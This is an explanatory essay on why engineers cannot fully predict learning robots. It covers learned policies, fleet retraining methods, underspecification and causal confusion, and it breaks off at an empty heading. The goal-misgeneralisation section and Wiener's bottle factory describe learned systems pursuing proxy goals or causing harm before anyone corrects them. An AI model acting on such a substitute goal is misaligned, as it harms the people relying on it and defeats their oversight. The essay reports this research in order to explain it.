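# Why engineers cannot fully predict what a learning robot will do

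## What does it mean for a robot's behaviour to be learned?

A robot's behaviour is learned when the link between what it senses and what it does is acquired through training on data. In older robots, a programmer specifies that link. A welding arm in a car plant repeats a path that somebody entered point by point, which works because everything around the arm is kept in its place. Homes and streets are less orderly, so engineers increasingly rely on learning when they build robots for them. For example, the test tasks in *HAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, include picking scattered clothes off a bed and loading them into a washing machine, moving a garment from a drying rod to a wardrobe, and half-kneeling to water a plant.

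Engineers choose a learning robot's hardware, training data and training method, but not each of its movements. They have to run the robot after training to find out much of what it will do.

### A written rule and a trained policy

An engineer might write a rule that stops a robot when an object is within one metre. In code, this is a comparison between a distance reading and the number 1. Anyone who reads that line knows, before the robot moves, what it will do at readings of 0.9 and 1.1 metres in every room. The rule may still work badly, for instance if the sensor misses a glass door, but an engineer who knows the sensor can predict that failure without testing the robot.

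It is hard to write rules that cover every situation. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He took the rule of stopping at a red traffic light and going at a green one, and asked what should happen if a fault shows both together. One may decide to stop because it is safest, but that decision may cause some further difficulty later. Turing concluded that it appears impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those that arise from traffic lights.

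Cloth is harder to write rules for than traffic lights, because a crumpled garment can lie in more shapes than anyone could list. People do still write programs for folding it. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) includes a trouser-folding skill in six readable commands: hold the trousers down with one hand, grasp the free edge with the other, carry it across, lower it on the far side, let go, press the crease. The order of the steps is clear, but most of the difficulty is in the "grasp" command. To carry it out, the robot must first find the edge of the trousers in a camera image, which is very hard to put into rules.

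A policy is roboticists' term for the function that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next actions. The one-metre rule is a very simple policy that a person wrote. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In symbols, a = π(o, ℓ; θ), where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction, θ the weights and a the action. Engineers write the general form of π, and training then sets the values of θ.

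### How a robot comes to fold shirts

*ALOE* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies after their first training, describes a two-armed robot that will serve as the running example here. The robot takes a T-shirt out of a 35 by 24 centimetre basket, spreads it flat and folds it. Its policy receives images from three cameras (one on the head and one on each wrist), 32 numbers describing the state of the robot's body, and the instruction "Fold the t-shirt". The policy computes 50 actions at a time, each made of 14 numbers, and the robot carries out five of them before the policy computes a new set.

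Everything specific to shirts comes from 150 demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task, often by remote control. In the simplest kind of training, a computer goes through the recordings moment by moment, compares the network's action with the person's, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Formally, it looks for the θ that makes the average of ‖π(oᵢ, ℓᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖² small over all recorded moments i. A saved version of the resulting weights is called a checkpoint.

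Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. According to *DeMaVLA* (2026), engineers build most recent VLAs by adding a part that produces actions to a model already trained on images and text. *DeMaVLA*'s own model folds several kinds of clothing from random starting positions with a single checkpoint, so it uses the same set of learned numbers for shirts and trousers.

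Engineers can also train a robot by reward. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. In *ALOE*, the robot gets a penalty if its gripper closes on nothing or on several layers of cloth, or if it shakes the clothes repeatedly, starts folding before flattening, flattens the garment again halfway through, hits the table, or runs past 10,000 steps. People wrote this list much as a programmer writes a rule, but it specifies only what is penalised. The robot learns through training how to move its arms to avoid the penalties.

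Rewards alone give a robot little information to learn from. Turing argued that if a teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Reward gives the robot one verdict per shirt, whereas a demonstration supplies 14 numbers at every step, which is a good reason to begin with demonstrations. Robots can also learn from new experience after this first training, by methods that differ considerably in their effects.

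### What stays designed

Much of the shirt-folding machine is usually not learned. Engineers typically write the motor control, the fast inner loop that drives each joint to its commanded position. They also set limits on force and speed, and fit an emergency stop that halts the motors whatever the network outputs. Perception and the choice of movement usually come from training. *Language-Guided Long Horizon Manipulation with LLM-based Planning and Visual Perception* (2025) describes a cloth-folding robot with clearly separated parts. One module transcribes the spoken command, a planner breaks it into small steps, a visual module predicts an action from the camera image and the current step, and an executor carries out that action. The boundary between learned and hand-written parts varies from robot to robot, and some walking machines learn much of their motor control too.

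Because of this division, an engineer can say in advance that the arm will not press harder than its limit, provided the hardware works. The engineer cannot be as sure where the arm will press, because that comes from the weights.

Designed behaviour is what engineers specified or intended the machine to do, such as fold the shirt and keep off the table. A learned disposition is how a trained policy would act across a range of situations, including ones not covered in its training. If a shirt arrives inside out, or with a child's hand resting on it, and no demonstration showed anything similar, the network will still output 14 numbers. Its weights already determine which movements are likely, although nobody chose those movements. A policy has dispositions in the same sense that a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, so the word does not imply that the robot wants anything.

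### Three things to predict

A laundry thinking of buying this robot might ask its maker what the robot will do. The question could mean several things, and some of the answers are much more reliable than others.

The laundry may want to know the robot's average success rate. The maker can estimate this without understanding the weights, by running the robot many times and counting the successes. Each run, from start to success or failure, is called a rollout. A few hundred rollouts give a decent estimate for shirts, baskets and lighting like those in the test.

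Engineers may also want to predict what the robot will do in a specific situation, such as when it is given a crumpled blue shirt with the left sleeve underneath. Someone who has the network's weights and the exact camera images can run the network to compute its output, but this is hardly prediction, because the images don't exist until the shirt is in front of the robot. *DeMaVLA* and many similar systems can also produce different movements from identical images on different runs, because they use flow matching, a method that represents a range of possible actions.

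Rare acts that nobody thought to ask about are the hardest to predict. Every penalty in *ALOE*'s list concerns something a person had thought of beforehand. The list has no entry for pulling the basket off the table or catching the sleeve of someone standing nearby, and a tester who counts only folded shirts would not record either. A success rate of 99 per cent does not rule out such acts, because a dropped shirt and a broken lamp each count as one failure, and a run may count as a success even if something odd happened during it.

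The claim that engineers cannot fully predict a learning robot is fairly modest. Under familiar conditions, they can often predict its success rate well and its next movement tolerably. They do much worse in strange situations and on questions they have not thought of.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

In 1950, Turing proposed writing a simpler program to match a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to match an adult's. The machine's teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still predict the pupil's behaviour "to some extent". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. He also did not expect learned processes to give completely certain results, because if they did, they could not be unlearnt.

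He also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though rules fix everything it does. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a while, and he offered the United States Constitution as a parallel. In the shirt-folding robot, the training procedure corresponds to the constitution, and the weights correspond to the laws made under it.

Turing was arguing against Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. In one version of her objection, a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often. He thought the contrary belief rested on the false assumption that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. Elsewhere in the paper, he considered the argument that people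 cannot be machines because no set of rules covers all their conduct. He replied that failing to find laws of behaviour by observation does not prove that there are none. His example was a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. A shirt-folding policy is easier to predict, because similar shirts mostly bring similar movements. But Turing's example shows that even a small, fully deterministic machine can be unpredictable to someone who sees only its behaviour.

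### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, Arthur Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel, who worked at IBM, had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter in the game. The program had to learn how much each factor should count, and even whether it should count for or against a move. Its fame later exceeded its strength, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a milestone that never lived up to its billing, but the argument that followed required only that the program play better than its author.

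Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought that people may come to understand any machine eventually, but that nothing guarantees they will do so before it has finished acting, when criticism is useless. Learning makes this worse, he argued, because the designer no longer effectively understands many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. A machine can do harm without being malicious. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it.

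Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that year. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a popular account of the quarrel, quotes his reply that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Gilbert Burck's magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) presents his case more fully. Samuel held that the checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person could not know. He argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, and that doing so requires more understanding than the machine will have. On this view, human control grows along with the machine's ability, because both depend on human understanding.

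Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things. Wiener's bottle factory needs only speed and a badly chosen goal to go wrong, not a will, so Samuel's remark about genies does not answer him. Samuel was right that everything in the shirt-folding policy traces back to code, data and chance, but what someone has "put in" may have consequences that nobody has worked out, which was Turing's point about surprise.

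His claim about understanding has held up less well. He allowed for one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people, but according to Burck he put the chance of building one at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. The devices under discussion were networks whose connections strengthen after successful responses, such as psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Today's robot policies belong to that family, and they did not have to copy a brain to be useful. Engineers got them to fold shirts by collecting demonstrations and adjusting weights, without first working out how a person recognises a collar. Samuel could look up how much each factor had come to count in his program because he had supplied the list of factors himself, but nobody supplies such a list for the weights of a VLA.

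## How does a robot take in new experience?

Each time a robot folds a shirt, it records camera images, joint positions and movements, and a person can add a note on whether the fold came out right. The robot learns nothing from these recordings until engineers run a procedure that uses them to update its weights, which changes how it behaves.

Engineers can use new experience to change a robot's behaviour in several ways. They can gather a batch of recordings, retrain the policy on them and install a new checkpoint, or they can keep training while the robots work and send out updated weights as they go. They can also leave the weights alone and either feed the policy a record of its past attempts or give the robot a library of prepared movements to search when something breaks. These methods differ in how quickly behaviour changes and in whether anyone can test the changed robot before it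 goes back to work.

### Retraining in rounds

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method for retraining a VLA on its own experience. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes using it for making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Engineers first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many kinds of robot. They then train it on demonstrations of a single task, which makes it good enough to start practising.

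Next, the robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. Roboticists call this an intervention, and the recording of it serves as a correction for the robot to learn from. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix only large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the run, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and a person steering the arms can do little about subtler things such as overall speed.

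The arms receive 50 commands a second, so a 200-second attempt at an espresso contains up to 10,000 of them, and one verdict at the end says little about which ones mattered. RECAP deals with this through a value function, a second neural network that estimates from the camera images how close the robot is to finishing. The reward behind it is simple. In an attempt that ends at step T, the reward at step t is

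- r_t = 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded
- r_t = −C if t = T and the attempt failed
- r_t = −1 at every other step

where C is a large constant. If someone adds up the rewards from any moment of a successful attempt to its end, the total is minus the number of steps that were left. A failed attempt gives a much lower total. The value function V learns to predict these totals, so a high value means that the robot will probably finish soon.

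The software then compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps (one second) later. The difference, called the advantage, is

A = (rewards over the 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose that V puts the robot 800 steps from a folded shirt. If V says 720 steps after the next second, the advantage is −50 − 720 + 800 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If it has dropped a sleeve and V now says 900 steps, the advantage is −150. (In practice the engineers rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.)

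Engineers set an advantage threshold for each task, then label actions above it positive and the rest negative. In the practice rounds, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the new robot data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they allowed only about 10 per cent, because the policy trained on the demonstrations was reliable but slow, and they wanted only the fastest stretches to count as positive. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the experts corrected well.

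Finally, the policy trains on all of the recordings, good and bad. Along with the images and the instruction, it receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and it learns to reproduce the recorded action. In the earlier notation, the policy becomes a = π(o, ℓ, I; θ), where I is the label. When the robot goes to work, the engineers always supply the positive label, although the clumsy movements remain in the training data under the negative one.

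The engineers also leave the label out of 30 per cent of the training examples, so the network learns how the robot moves both with and without it. When they run the robot, they can exaggerate the difference between the two. Amin and colleagues found that a strong exaggeration can make the motions too aggressive, so they use a moderate one. A checkpoint alone does not determine the robot's behaviour, because settings like this one can change how it moves while the weights stay the same.

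### Why each round starts over

After each round of practice, Amin and colleagues go back to the pre-trained checkpoint and train it on everything collected for the task so far, rather than continuing from the weights that the previous round produced. They found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds, although they think continuing from the latest model might also work.

Drift here means gradual, unintended movement away from the original model. If every round built on the last, a small fault from one round would carry into the next. When each round starts over, only the recordings carry forward, so a habit that appears in both the old and new checkpoints was learned from the data each time. To predict what will survive the next round, engineers have to examine the accumulated recordings as well as the current robot.

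Training in rounds also lets people intervene. Operators decide what counts as success, and engineers set the threshold and choose when to retrain. The weights do not change between rounds. Engineers can test a new checkpoint before installing it and restore the old one if the new one performs poorly.

### Espresso, laundry, boxes and one collar

Practice improved performance on all of the tasks that Amin and colleagues measured. When making espresso and in a laundry task with 11 kinds of item, the robots completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as they had after training on demonstrations, and they failed about half as often. Success rates passed 90 per cent on every task except that laundry task, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The team also ran the policy for 13 hours straight making espresso drinks and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar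 laundry in a new home.

Improvement was uneven. In box assembly, the number completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second. Each round added 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Someone who saw only the first round's result could reasonably have concluded that the method did not work on boxes.

A robot's behavior also depends on how engineers use the recordings. Amin and colleagues gave the same data on T-shirts and shorts to two established reinforcement learning methods. One, which gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, produced a policy that succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. The other remained stable only when the engineers kept each update small, and it did not perform well. All three policies learned from the same data, so engineers cannot predict how a robot will behave just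 from knowing what it has experienced.

The most informative experiment about prediction concerned one recurring mistake. The team laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table, in a position from which the existing policy often folded it wrongly. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing upwards within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The paper's main text attributes this result to reinforcement learning alone, without any intervention data, but its appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment. It is therefore unclear how much human correction contributed.

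Either way, the engineers changed the behaviour by changing what they counted as success. They did not have to find the weights responsible for the collar or write a rule about collars. But somebody had to notice the collars first. Nothing in those two rounds would have pushed the robot to change a habit that no one had complained about, though the habit could have changed anyway without anyone noticing.

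### Updating robots while they work

A RECAP robot's policy doesn't change until the next round of training. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) shortened this wait by training continuously while the robots worked. They connected 16 two-armed robots from the manufacturer AgiBot to a central computer. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other 12 worked in groups of three, making tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or packing shoes into a box. All 16 pooled their experience to train one shared policy, which is called fleet learning. The tea-making robots' experience could therefore change the policy that the shoe-packing robots used.

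The shared policy first trained on stored data, which included demonstrations, earlier robot attempts, both good and bad, and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways the task could fail. The robots then worked for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of new experience. They uploaded each finished attempt to a central computer, which trained on a mixture of old and new recordings and sent updated weights to the fleet every 50 training steps. People could take over when an attempt needed correcting.

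Success earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0. From this, a network called a critic learned to score a proposed stretch of movement by how likely it was to lead to success. If s is the situation, a the movement and Q(s, a) the critic's score, training pushes the policy towards

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

Here π_ref is the fixed policy learned from demonstrations, and ∝ means "in proportion to". A movement that was common in the demonstrations remains likely unless the critic gives it a low score. The smaller λ is, the further the critic can move the policy away from the demonstrations.

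RECAP trains the policy to reproduce recorded movements made by a person or a robot. Wang and colleagues also use the critic to calculate which small change to a movement would raise its score, and they train the policy in that direction. This difference matters for prediction because the policy can shift towards movements that appear in no recording. The quality of those movements depends on the critic, which is a learned network with its own errors. The team limited the possible changes during deployment by freezing the part of the policy that handles images and language and training only the part that generates movements.

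The shared policy scored an average of 0.95 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 after demonstrations alone and 0.88 after training on the stored data. Wang and colleagues also built their own versions of two rival methods, RECAP and HG-DAgger, and each averaged 0.85. HG-DAgger is an older method in which people take over when the robot errs and the policy learns to imitate them. The gap was wider on the four long tasks, where continuous updating averaged 0.91, RECAP 0.77 and HG-DAgger 0.73.

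The paper's summary calls the 0.95 a success rate, which overstates the result. The grocery tasks have plain success rates, but for the long tasks a human evaluator gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the score is the average. A robot that always failed exactly one of the seven steps in making tea would score 0.86 without ever making tea properly. The tea score of 0.89 is clearly better than the 0.64 that the policy achieved after demonstrations, but it does not measure how often the robot makes tea properly.

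### Ninety-six robots learning from their own successes

A company with a thousand robots can't easily hire a thousand experts to watch them and intervene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Collective Experience Learning, a method that begins with human demonstrations and corrections but then continues without new ones. After that, people only reset the scene, watch for safety and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

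Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy learns by imitating them. Failed attempts never serve as examples to imitate. They are used to decide which successes deserve more attention, in the following steps:

1. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of it, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
2. It searches the store for successful attempts that contain a similar stretch, comparing both the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The matching stretch can last as long as the failed one or up to about twice as long.
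3. It keeps the ten closest matches and extends each by a second at both ends.
4. It raises the priority of those stretches, so that training draws on them more often.

Each recorded stretch i has a priority w_i, and training picks it with probability w_i divided by the sum of all the priorities. After each failure, the old priority is multiplied by a factor ρ (0.88 in the main experiments), and any overlap with a newly matched stretch adds to it. If robots keep fumbling the lid of a phone box, training will concentrate on recordings in which some robot in the fleet closed the lid properly.

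Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five tasks and tested each one 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data. The starting policies in the table had already learned from demonstrations and corrections.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
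| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The policies also beat people who operated the same robots by remote control, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Only phone packaging used all 96 robots, so the headline number applies only to that task. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a bigger fleet also meant more data. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of many different robots from that of many attempts.

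Some variations in training left the robots performing worse than when they started. With 16 robots, the standard method raised phone packaging from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent. When Yu and colleagues switched off the search and let training draw evenly on all of the successes, the result was 64.2 per cent. Leaving out the extra second at each end of a matched stretch gave 57.5 per cent, and sending out new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0 per cent. With only eight robots, even the standard method ended below its starting point on phone packaging and stool assembly.

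A robot trained on its own successes can get worse. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough update on evenly chosen successes raises the chance of success, and that favouring the stretches related to failures raises it further. But the theorem covers only a single small step, using successes from the current policy. Real training takes many steps and reuses older recordings, and in the experiment evenly chosen successes made the robots worse. The engineers therefore had to run the method to find out whether it worked, even though the proof explains why it might.

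### Which version is the robot running?

In continuous updating, people choose the schedule in advance, and software sends each new set of weights to the robots. The robots do not all update at once. Yu and colleagues note that robots assigned to the same task may be running different versions of the shared policy as learning goes on. Wang and colleagues' robots also work independently and collect new weights separately. Two robots packing phones side by side might have been running different policies.

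Because a robot's weights change as it learns, anyone who investigates an odd movement needs to know which version of the policy produced it. A version that existed for a few hundred training steps may be gone by the time somebody asks. In Yu and colleagues' system, remote servers compute the movements and tag every reply to a robot with the version number of the policy that produced it. The researchers use these tags to run the system, but an investigator would need the same information.

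Ordinary breakdowns also affect what a fleet learns. The 96-robot run collected 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours of operation. Something failed about every 22 minutes, although the faults took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' total time. Individual robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts, so some workstations supplied far more of the shared experience than others. A crash could also have caused the system to pair one process's camera images with movements computed for another. Yu and colleagues point out that such a mismatch would raise no error and would enter training unnoticed, so they built identity checks to discard mismatched data.

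### Learning from a stored history

A robot's behavior can also change from one day to the next while its weights stay the same. VLRLA, a method published in October 2026, uses a stored history of the robot's attempts and the rewards they earned to choose its actions. Similarly, an earlier message to a chatbot can change a later answer.

The policy in this case is a = π(o, ℓ, h; θ), where h is the history. Only h changes, as the system adds what happened and the reward to it after each attempt. On the next attempt, the network takes in the longer history with the new camera images and may produce a different movement. Engineers decide beforehand what the history records, and the original training determines how the network uses it. Whoever or whatever supplies the rewards therefore directly influences the robot's next movements.

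A stored history is easier to undo than retraining. An engineer can restore the factory policy by deleting the history, but can remove the effects of a bad experience from retrained weights only by restoring an older checkpoint. However, a stored history also makes testing a checkpoint less informative, because two robots with identical weights may act differently if one has an empty history and the other has a month of failed attempts. A tester would therefore have to specify which histories the test covered, and there are far too many possible histories to test them all.

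### The robot that lost a leg

Robots could adapt quickly before any of these systems existed. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues showed in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) that a six-legged robot could recover from damage, such as a missing leg, in less than two minutes. Retraining a network would have taken far too long, so they did most of the computation before the damage happened.

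The researchers began with a computer simulation of the intact robot and described each gait by the fraction of time each of its six legs touched the ground. With five levels for each leg, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A search program looked for the fastest gait for each combination and found gaits for about 13,000 of them. The result was a map of these gaits, each with a predicted speed.

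When the damaged robot slowed down, the software picked a promising gait from the map, had the robot try it for a few seconds and measured its speed. If the gait did badly, the software also lowered its predictions for similar gaits, so one poor result could rule out a whole region of the map. It then chose the next gait by considering both predicted speed and uncertainty, and stopped when a gait was nearly as fast as the highest speed it still predicted for any gait in the map. This process required no diagnosis of the damage and changed no weights, and nobody approved the new gait.

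Engineers can in principle list everything this sort of robot might do, since every candidate is in the map before the robot leaves the laboratory. But nobody watches 13,000 gaits, and their speeds come from a simulation of an undamaged robot. The map can also contain gaits that the engineers didn't expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such stories by Joel Lehman and colleagues, reports that the researchers expected no solution for the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground. The search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

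Later work replaced the trials with continuous adjustment. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation under many combinations of friction, load and terrain. One network learned to walk when given a compact summary of the current conditions, and another learned to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements. When the ground becomes slippery, for example, a real robot's estimate adjusts within fractions of a second, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Anusha Nagabandi, Ignasi Clavera and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the effects of a robot's movements and to adapt its predictions using a few moments of recent data. They tested it on a small legged robot that had lost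 a leg.

### What the engineers asked for

In all these systems, engineers specified a result but not most of the movements that would produce it. The six-legged robot had to go forward quickly. Wang and colleagues rewarded completing a task, and Amin and colleagues rewarded completing it in fewer steps. Nobody specified how tightly to hold a cup, which way to move an elbow around the coffee machine, or what to do after a near miss.

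Engineers can write rules for how a robot does a task as well as for the result. Yu and colleagues' scoring rules for the test trials run to several pages. A flower-arranging robot fails if it moves the vase by more than two centimetres. A phone-packing robot fails if it grasps at nothing three times in a row or makes no progress for more than eight seconds, and a stool-assembly trial ends if the robot pokes the table. The rules also specify which arm should do what, and in what order, but like the penalties in *ALOE*, they cover only what somebody had thought of.

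The studies also measured little beyond the tasks the robots had trained on. Wang and colleagues tested one policy on eight tasks, including making tea and stocking shelves. All eight scores were higher than after demonstrations alone, so no task had got worse as others improved. However, they reported no results for other tasks, and they acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. Yu and colleagues tested each policy on its own task, though on robots that it had not learned from. Cully and colleagues judged the damaged robot's gaits by speed, so a gait that scraped the floor would have scored as well as an equally fast one that did not. Amin and colleagues' café policy can also make lattes and iced Americanos and wipe down the machine, but they report measurements only for the double espresso.

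## Why does the training data not settle what the robot will do?

Engineers can keep every recording a robot learned from and still not know how it will behave. One reason is that many policies fit the same recordings but can act differently in situations the recordings do not cover. Another is that a robot's movements affect what it senses next, so a small difference early in a task can become a large one by the end.

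The two problems make each other worse. A shirt-folding robot that grips a sleeve slightly too low may soon face a tangle that appears in no demonstration. Its response depends on which of the many possible policies training happened to produce.

### Many policies fit the same recordings

Suppose that in all 150 shirt-folding demonstrations, the basket stands to the robot's left and is the only white object in view. One policy might find the basket by its position and another by its colour. Both would reproduce the recordings equally well, so engineers could not tell from the training error which one they had. They would find out when somebody moved the basket or left a white towel on the table.

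D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that engineers kept out of training. The procedure returns only one of these models, and which one can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used as starting weights.

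The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the growth rate is also 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the standard formula for the peak gives about 30 per cent of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Which fit the computer found depended on the value of D where it started its search.

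Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary images held out from training, the networks were 75.9 per cent accurate, with a spread of only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests on groups of near-identical models like these, using inputs that differed from the training data in some chosen way. In every field they examined, including medical imaging and language, models with equal scores on ordinary data performed differently on the stress tests.

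A genetics experiment in the same paper shows that the ordinary score can be a poor guide to how a model will perform on different data. The researchers built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using a different selection from groups of genetic variants that tend to occur together. The models performed similarly on British people, whose data they had learned from, but varied much more on people from other backgrounds. Their rankings on the two groups were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

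Underspecification is a different problem from misleading data. Models trained on recordings that misrepresent the world should tend to fail in the same way, but when the problem is underspecification, retraining on identical data with a new seed may produce a different failure. D'Amour and colleagues did not study robots, but their finding gives robot makers a reason not to assume that a retrained policy will handle strange situations as the last one did, even if both fold the same share of ordinary shirts.

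### The brake light

More information can make an imitating robot perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Someone who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, so in the recordings the light is an excellent predictor of the driver's next action. The network can achieve a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, no person presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

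*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes both the light and the braking to a common cause, the hazard on the road. The driver always reacted to the hazard and the light always followed, so the recordings cannot separate the light from the braking. De Haan and colleagues call the resulting mistake causal misidentification, though causal confusion is now the more common term.

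De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake light thought experiment on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Both kinds of network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. When the networks controlled the tasks themselves, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's held-out actions better but played worse.

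De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another team's results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent positions predicted driving data held out from training better than a policy without them, with an error measure of 0.834 against 0.989. When it drove in the game, however, it covered little more than half the distance that the other policy did, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

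Information about a robot's own joints can cause the same problem. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an account by a master's student at the University of Toronto, describes training a VLA for a Stanford competition in simulated household tasks. The model predicted held-out actions well, but the robot mostly jittered in place, with an occasional violent jerk. According to the student, the model had learned to continue whatever movement the joints were already making. That works on recordings, where the arm is nearly always moving, but a robot standing still has no movement to continue. The symptom matches the one de Haan and colleagues describe, but this is an informal report from a team whose final competition score was 1.78 per cent, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

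### The coin at the end of the level

Engineers who train by reward face a similar ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it somewhere else, the character generally ran past it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

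This is called goal misgeneralisation. A policy keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it acts as though it were pursuing a different reward that coincided with the intended one in training. Like "disposition", the word "goal" here only describes a pattern of behaviour. The ordinary kind of failure, in which a policy does nothing sensible, is easier to notice and often does less harm. A robot that stalls in front of an unfamiliar shirt needs a reset, but one that skilfully folds the tablecloth on a table set for dinner may break the dishes.

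In a second game, the training reward was always a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered the network a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to get there. Nothing in the training data made colour a better guide than shape, so a person could not have predicted this choice by studying the reward.

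Even a researcher who has watched the failure may not know what the network learned. The CoinRun character could have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which suggested that it had learned to move right. They also found that the part of the system that estimates future reward and the part that chooses the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

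### A robot arm that followed the camera angle

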